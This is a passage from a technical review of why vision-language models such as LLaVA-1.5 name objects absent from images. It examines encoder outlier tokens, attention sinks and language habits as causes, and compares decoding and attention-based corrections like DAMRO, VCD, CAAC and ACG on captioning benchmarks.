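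This is the most carefully controlled evidence that a specific region can cause a false answer. However, more than three quarters of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so such regions explain only some of the errors. In the remaining cases, the model may have relied on several regions at once or on none.

### Outliers or look-alikes

The regions that these experiments identify mostly look like the objects falsely named. In Che and colleagues' examples, a false "television" attends to a microwave with a glass panel, a false "laptop" to a black notebook, and a false "baseball glove" to a baseball. Some false words attend to several regions, which often resemble the named object too.

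None of the three studies measured how many of the removed patches were encoder outliers. Che and colleagues picked layer 15 partly because the attention sinks that dominate most other layers are much weaker there, so their selection favors look-alikes. A selection based on layer 32 would probably have included many more sinks. Wang and colleagues used later layers and acknowledge that sinks may have added noise to their selection.

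In a more informative control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the same patches at three points: the original picture, the encoder's output and the decoder's input. The share of captions with a false object fell from 49.6% by a similar amount each time, to 39.0%, 40.4% and 38.8% respectively. They conclude that the problem comes from the image itself and has little to do with the encoder or projector.

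The result fits look-alike patches better than patches that the encoder used to store a summary of the scene. All three changes would remove a patch's resemblance to an apple, but blanking the pixels should have worked less well if the patches stored a summary. A blank patch looks like the background where outliers tend to form, and Lu and colleagues found that CLIP produces replacements when it loses its usual outliers. However, fragile captions would also respond similarly to all three changes.

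Li and colleagues' experiment couldn't have identified a background outlier as the cause, because every candidate was a labeled object. They also covered control areas, which contain no labeled objects and are more like the background where outliers form. This changed almost nothing, but many of these areas may not have included an outlier, and covering pixels doesn't stop the encoder from forming one.

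The candidate objects don't have to look like the reported object either. If covering a knife stops the model from reporting a fork, the knife may have looked like a fork or made a fork seem likely. The experiment shows that the answer depended on the knife but doesn't show which of these happened.

Another experiment inside the vision encoder also links hallucination to tokens other than the outliers. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) changed the value vectors of encoder tokens during what they call the focus phase of processing. Hallucination was particularly sensitive to the values of tokens that received little attention. Replacing or neutralizing these values lowered the probability of false objects and affected real ones much less. An encoder token can therefore contribute to hallucinations without standing out in an attention map, though this doesn't show that the outliers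 are harmless.

### What the text alone makes likely

A language model can also name an object that isn't in the picture out of habit. A caption that already mentions a stove, a sink and a refrigerator is likely to mention a microwave next, whatever the picture shows. In the cases that Wang and colleagues attribute to such habits, the model was often attending to something it could identify correctly. Before one false "microwave", it attended to a region that the logit lens decoded as "vent". Covering that region shifted the attention elsewhere but did not remove "microwave" from the caption.

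*Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) examined which other words a model ranks as likely when it names an object that isn't in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described 500 COCO images and named an absent object 190 times. In 63.2% of these cases, at least one object that was in the image ranked among the 50 most likely alternatives. In 95.8%, at least one ranked among the top 500, out of a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens.

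The model therefore often ranks a correct object high even when it picks a false one. This alone doesn't show that language habits cause the error. The test counts any object in the picture, including ones the caption has already mentioned, and common objects such as people and tables would rank high in many captions even without an image.

Cho and Kim's next test is more telling. They removed the image, kept the caption's earlier words and scored the next word again. At each word, they recorded the highest score of any object in the picture and of any object not in it:

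| Words in the comparison | Image | Best true object | Best false object | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | With | 24.49 | 20.24 | 4.25 |
| All words | Without | 21.83 | 22.66 | −0.83 |
| Words that name a false object | With | 32.00 | 36.44 | −4.44 |
| Words that name a false object | Without | 30.26 | 35.23 | −4.97 |

The paper calls these values probabilities, but they are hard to read as percentages, because false objects would then average 20% at every word, including words like "the". The differences are still informative. Over all words, the image shifted the balance toward true objects by about 5.1. Where the model hallucinated, the image shifted the balance by only 0.5, so the false object was ahead by nearly as much with the image as without it.

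The model did use the picture to write the earlier words of the caption, though. It could have misread a patch and written "kitchen", after which the text alone would favor a microwave. The experiment shows that the text was enough to favor the false object at that point, but not that the error began in the text.

*NoLan* (2026) adds evidence that the encoder isn't always at fault. It took questions on which LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated, from the version of POPE that chooses absent objects at random, and tested whether the model's CLIP encoder could tell if the object was present. The encoder was right 83% of the time. The information was therefore usually available somewhere in the encoder, but it could have been lost on the way to the decoder, for instance when the [CLS] token was discarded.

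Estimates of how often language habits are the main cause of hallucinations differ widely. The share is about a third based on Wang and colleagues' ratio, but Che and colleagues attribute only 8.6% to language habits and 80% to what they call visual bias. They added heavy noise to the images and found that 20% of the false objects survived. Zeroing the most attended tokens in the clean image had failed to remove 43% of those survivors, which make up 8.6% of all the false objects.

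This calculation probably understates the role of language. Noise also hides the stove and the refrigerator, so a microwave that the model added out of habit would disappear from the caption too and count as visual. The 8.6% also excludes false objects that appeared only in the noisy images, which were most of the false objects there. Many of these probably came from habit, since there was so little left to see.

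The model's language habits could also produce the correlation that Gong and colleagues found. If the earlier text already makes "clock" the most likely next word and the picture has no clock to attend to, more attention may go to outliers without affecting the word choice. Blocking the outliers just before the model writes a false word, while keeping the earlier caption fixed, would help separate the two explanations. If the word's probability stayed the same, the attention to outliers would be a by-product of the mistake.

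## Whether changing the pattern changes the description

If attention to the encoder's outliers causes false descriptions, weakening the outliers' influence should make descriptions more accurate. Gong and colleagues built a correction called DAMRO on this idea, and it lowers the number of false objects in captions. DAMRO uses contrastive decoding, which runs a model twice on different inputs and adjusts the scores of possible next words by comparing the two runs. This leaves the decoder's attention unchanged, whereas other methods change that attention and so test its role more directly.

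### How DAMRO adjusts a word's score

DAMRO first selects the image tokens that receive the most attention from [CLS] in the encoder's final layer, ten in LLaVA-1.5 and four in InstructBLIP. For each word of the reply, the decoder then runs once with all the image tokens and once with only the selected ones. The text is the same both times. Each run gives every word *w* a score, which softmax would normally turn into a probability. DAMRO combines the two scores:

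$$s(w)=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{full}}(w)-\alpha\,s_{\text{outlier}}(w)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula is the same as adding $\alpha\,(s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{outlier}})$ to the full score, so a word's score rises if it is higher with the whole picture than with the outliers alone.

Suppose a photo shows a bench and no clock, and the model is choosing between those two words. With all the image tokens, "bench" scores 2.0 and "clock" scores 2.2, so the false word is slightly ahead. With the outliers alone, "bench" scores 0.5 and "clock" scores 1.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the final score is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 for "bench" and 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.40 for "clock", so "bench" is now ahead.

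Gong and colleagues pick each word at random according to its probability, so the model would still write "clock" 41% of the time, down from 55%. With an $\alpha$ of 2, which they used for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, that share would fall to 12%.

Subtraction can also favor a word that is unlikely given the full image. If "zebra" scored −2 with the full image and −12 with the outliers, its combined score would be 3.0, higher than that of "bench". DAMRO therefore drops any word whose probability with the full image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

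The correction helps only when the outliers raise the false word's score more than the true word's. If they correctly indicated a park, the subtraction would lower the score of "bench" as well. The decoder also still attends to the outliers in the full run.

### Fewer false objects in captions, more "yes" answers

Gong and colleagues tested DAMRO by asking LLaVA-1.5 for short captions of 500 COCO photos. With DAMRO, the share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the photo fell from 12.4% to 6.0%. DAMRO also raised the average F1 on POPE from 80.5 to 84.7.

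The DAMRO paper compares DAMRO with two earlier contrastive methods. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) gives the second run a noisy version of the picture, and M3ID gives it no picture. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall for each version of POPE.

| Method | Image in the second run | Captions with a false object | POPE F1 | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
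|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 | – | 12.4% | 80.5 | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| DAMRO | Ten outlier tokens | 6.0% | 84.7 | 81.1% | 10.5% |
| VCD | Noisy image | 7.6% | 84.9 | 83.8% | 13.8% |
| M3ID | None | 9.2% | 82.9 | 75.2% | 6.2% |

With DAMRO, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for absent objects slightly more often than without it. These false "yes" answers fell only on POPE's easiest version, from 6.1% to 4.7%, and rose from 14.2% to 17.0% on the adversarial version. The model's F1 rose because it missed fewer objects that were present. The POPE gain is therefore not evidence that DAMRO reduces hallucination, although the caption result does support that claim.

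On four parts of MME, LLaVA-1.5's total rose from 537 to 593 out of 800, mostly because its counting score rose from 98 to 132. Its score for recognizing whether an object is present fell from 185 to 180.

InstructBLIP's total score rose from 407 to 426, but its counting score fell from 75 to 65 and its position score from 68 to 61. Gong and colleagues suspect that the model relies on certain outlier tokens for spatial reasoning. But InstructBLIP was no better than chance at either task to begin with, so the drops are weak evidence about which tokens it uses.

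### What a successful correction shows about the cause

VCD matched DAMRO on POPE without using the encoder's attention. DAMRO did better on captioning, but only by eight captions out of 500, in a test with randomly sampled words and a single random seed. On LLaVA-NeXT, both methods lowered the share of captions with a false object from 4.2% to 3.0%.

In all three contrastive methods, the second run has the full text but a degraded picture or none. The model's language habits influence both runs, so subtracting the second from the first reduces that influence. DAMRO could therefore work even if the outliers were harmless.

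A direct control would repeat DAMRO with ten randomly chosen image tokens in the second run instead of the outliers. If random tokens worked as well, the benefit would come from the contrast with an incomplete picture. If the outliers worked clearly better, the benefit would depend on something specific to them, though that might be their useful summary of the scene rather than misleading content.

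Gong and colleagues don't include this control. The main comparisons in the later papers discussed below don't provide it either, because they leave out DAMRO.

It is also unclear whether DAMRO's caption result would hold for longer descriptions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on detailed descriptions of 500 photos. VCD raised the share of descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the photo from 55.2% to 57.8%. AvisC, a related method that singles out heavily attended image tokens before applying a contrast, raised it to 60.4%.

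*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which the share rose from 48.8% to 56.3% with VCD. Part of this increase may come from random word choice, because the unmodified model always took the most likely word. With random word choice, the unmodified model's share was 50.6% to 52.8%, still below VCD's. A contrast with a weakened image can therefore help in short captions and hurt in long ones.

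### Moving attention away from the decoder's sinks

Kang and colleagues identified the decoder's own sinks and stopped the text from attending to them. Performance barely changed, but it clearly dropped when they masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens instead.

If attention to these sinks were a major cause of errors, masking them should have helped noticeably. The experiment doesn't directly test Gong and colleagues' claim, because its definition of a sink leaves out most encoder outliers. But its result is consistent with the finding that LLaVA's average scores hardly change when researchers remove the outliers or move them into a test-time register.

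Kang and colleagues then tried to put the sinks' attention to better use with a method called Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR). It first selects attention heads that focus on the image. For the hallucination tests, a head qualifies if it gives at least 20% of its attention to the image and at least half of that goes to image tokens other than sinks. In those heads, VAR takes 60% of the attention on all sinks and divides it among the ordinary image tokens:

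$$a'_j=a_j+\Omega\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_{k\in N}a_k},\qquad \Omega=0.6\sum_{k\in S}a_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on ordinary image token *j*, *N* is the set of ordinary image tokens, and *S* is the set of sinks in both the image and the text. Each ordinary token receives a share in proportion to the attention it already had.

Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the start token, 10% to an image sink, 30% to ordinary image tokens and 10% to other text. VAR moves 30 percentage points from the start token and 6 from the image sink to the ordinary image tokens, raising their share to 66%. Because most of the added attention comes from the start token, an improvement with VAR wouldn't show that the image sink was harmful.

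The improvements on captions were small. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a false object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. Across six models, the drop ranged from 0.4 percentage points in Qwen2-VL-7B to 3.3 in LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.5.

When Kang and colleagues gave the sinks' attention to text tokens instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE F1 fell from 85.9 to 70.3. The benefit therefore depends on moving attention to the informative parts of the image, not just away from the sinks. It also depends on choosing the right heads, since applying the change to every head left the model unable to produce usable answers.

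### Evening out attention and strengthening the image

Fazli and colleagues' method, CAAC, adjusts the attention pattern that appears regardless of what the image shows. To measure this pattern, they gave the model a meaningless image and recorded how each head divided its attention among the image tokens. When the model processes real images, CAAC partly evens out the pattern in the first ten decoder layers.

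CAAC's other step increases attention to the image when the model is uncertain. If the most likely next word has a probability below 25%, CAAC multiplies the image tokens' attention scores by up to 1.5 before the softmax. At a probability of 20%, the multiplier is 1.4. As written, this raises attention only to tokens with positive scores, because multiplying a score of −1 by 1.4 lowers it to −1.4.

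CAAC reduced the share of long descriptions containing a false object from 55.2% to 39.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.6% to 37.4% in InstructBLIP. When Fazli and colleagues tested CAAC's two steps separately in InstructBLIP, each reduced hallucination, but combining them reduced it most.

The effect of evening out attention is some of the better evidence that a fixed attention pattern contributes to false descriptions. Like any blank-image test, this one doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the encoder or the decoder.

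Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, likewise intervene when the model is uncertain, but they try to increase attention only to the relevant patches. Their method, CAI, measures how similar the current text token's vector is to each image token's vector in the decoder's lowest layer. In deeper layers, if the prediction is uncertain enough, it raises each image token's attention score by an amount that depends on this similarity. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, they report fewer hallucinations, even without contrastive decoding.

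However, CAI's formula can also strengthen sinks. It multiplies the absolute value of each attention score by a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, then adds the result to the score. A sink with a score of 8 and a weight of 0.5 would gain 4, while even a perfectly matching patch with a score of 5 would gain less than 3.7. If CAI reduces hallucination, it probably doesn't do it by suppressing sinks.

Lei and colleagues also caution against crediting attention for the success of combined methods. PAI, an earlier method, strengthens attention to the image and applies contrastive decoding. They found that PAI's attention change had little effect alone and that most of the gain came from contrastive decoding.

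*Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* moves the contrast inside the decoder. At each layer, its method, ACG, calculates the current token's attention output twice, once with all tokens ($O_{\text{all}}$) and once with the image tokens masked ($O_{\text{text}}$). It then strengthens the difference:

$$O_{\text{new}}=O_{\text{all}}+\gamma\,\Delta_{\perp}$$

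Here $\Delta_{\perp}$ is the difference $O_{\text{all}}-O_{\text{text}}$ without the part that points along $O_{\text{text}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Removing that part keeps the correction from changing how strongly the layer follows the text. If $O_{\text{all}}$ is (2, 1) and $O_{\text{text}}$ is (1, 0), the difference is (1, 1), and removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). With the $\gamma$ of 2.4 used for LLaVA-1.5, the new output is (2, 3.4).

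With a limit of 128 tokens per description, ACG lowered the share of descriptions that mentioned a false object from 56.2% to 21.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.0% to 10.8% in MiniGPT-4. With a limit of 512 tokens, the share fell from 31.2% to 25.2% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

The LLaVA-1.5 baseline looks unusually weak. In the main comparison, 18.3% of the objects the unmodified model named were false, and its F1 for naming objects was 70.6. In another experiment in the same paper, the unmodified model scored 12.1% and 77.6. ACG scored 4.8% and 74.4, so it greatly reduced false objects with either baseline, but its F1 may have fallen rather than risen.

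ACG strengthens everything that attention to the image contributes, including whatever the outliers supply. If the outliers were a major source of false objects, we might expect ACG to increase hallucination. But the result doesn't rule out that the outliers do some harm, because ACG also strengthens the evidence from hundreds of other patches.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer words

A model can also lower its CHAIR scores by stopping early, since false objects tend to appear late in a description. In the results reported for ACG, lowering the limit from 128 to 64 tokens reduced the unmodified LLaVA-1.5's share of descriptions with a false object from 56.2% to 25.2%, while F1 fell only from 70.6 to 68.5. ACG reduced the share by about 8 more points at 64 tokens, to 16.8%, compared with a reduction of 35 points at 128 tokens.

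Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in latent steering, which adds a fixed vector to the decoder's internal vectors to reduce hallucination. One such method, VTI, made LLaVA-1.5's descriptions 19% shorter. To find out why, they forced the model to follow the same text with and without VTI. At each step, they compared the score of the token that ends the reply with the best score of any other token. VTI consistently narrowed the gap, making the model more likely to stop.

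Another steering method, Nullu, barely changed the length but made the model use rare words more often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that both methods' steering vectors capture other features of the model's writing along with hallucination. Their own method, MESA, learns a change to the image tokens that encourages hallucination while affecting other predictions as little as possible, then steers the model in the opposite direction.

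The table compares these methods with VCD and CAAC. "Recall" is the share of the objects in the picture that the description names.

| Method and model | Descriptions with a false object, before / after | Recall, before / after | Average length, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD, LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% / 56.3% | 77.7% / 77.1% | 98.7 / 99.6 |
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% / 40.7% | 77.7% / 75.1% | 98.7 / 80.3 |
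| Nullu, LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% / 44.8% | 77.7% / 75.1% | 98.7 / 97.8 |
| MESA, LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% / 31.0% | 77.7% / 75.8% | 98.7 / 93.5 |
| CAAC, LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2% / 39.2% | 73.8% / 73.9% | 103.9 / 81.9 |
| CAAC, InstructBLIP | 55.6% / 37.4% | 71.1% / 72.6% | 111.2 / 88.4 |

MESA reduced false objects more than VTI did while shortening the descriptions by only 5%, so shorter output can't explain most of its effect. When the model chose words at random, MESA shortened the descriptions by about 8% to 11%.

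CAAC made descriptions about a fifth shorter in both models, although Fazli and colleagues describe the reduction as a few percent. Recall, the share of the picture's objects that a description names, didn't fall, so the models weren't simply naming fewer objects. They may have dropped closing sentences that added little except false objects. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, that share did fall, from 50.4% to 47.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 52.7% to 47.8% in InstructBLIP.

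Gong and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length with their main caption result for DAMRO. They also had GPT-4V, a commercial vision-language model, rate LLaVA-1.5's answers to 90 questions on a ten-point scale. The average rating for detail rose from 5.1 to 6.1 with DAMRO, which suggests that the method doesn't work just by making the model say less. But the short-caption test used different questions, so these ratings can't show whether the captions in that test named fewer objects.

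Varying ACG's strength shows the trade-off most clearly. In LLaVA-1.5, strong guidance in all layers nearly eliminated false objects but left very little description. Guidance in only the last eight layers had a smaller effect on false objects and barely changed the description's length.

| Layers with guidance | Strength $\gamma$ | Descriptions with a false object | F1 for naming objects | Average length |
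|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 1.0 | 47.4% | 77.8 | 91.6 |
| All 32 | 2.0 | 33.0% | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| All 32 | 2.4 | 21.0% | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| All 32 | 3.0 | 6.2% | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Last 8 | 0.5 | 44.0% | 76.9 | 93.5 |
| Last 8 | 4.0 | 39.4% | 78.9 | 92.5 |
| Last 8 | 10.0 | 36.0% | 75.7 | 90.7 |

Raising the strength from 0.5 to 4.0 in the last eight layers lowered the share of descriptions with a false object by 4.6 percentage points, while length fell by only 1% and F1 rose. Strengthening the image's contribution can therefore reduce hallucination without shortening the description, though by much less than the results for all layers suggest. To separate the reduction in hallucination from the effect of shorter descriptions in the other methods, researchers could cut the unmodified model's descriptions to the length of the corrected ones before counting false objects.
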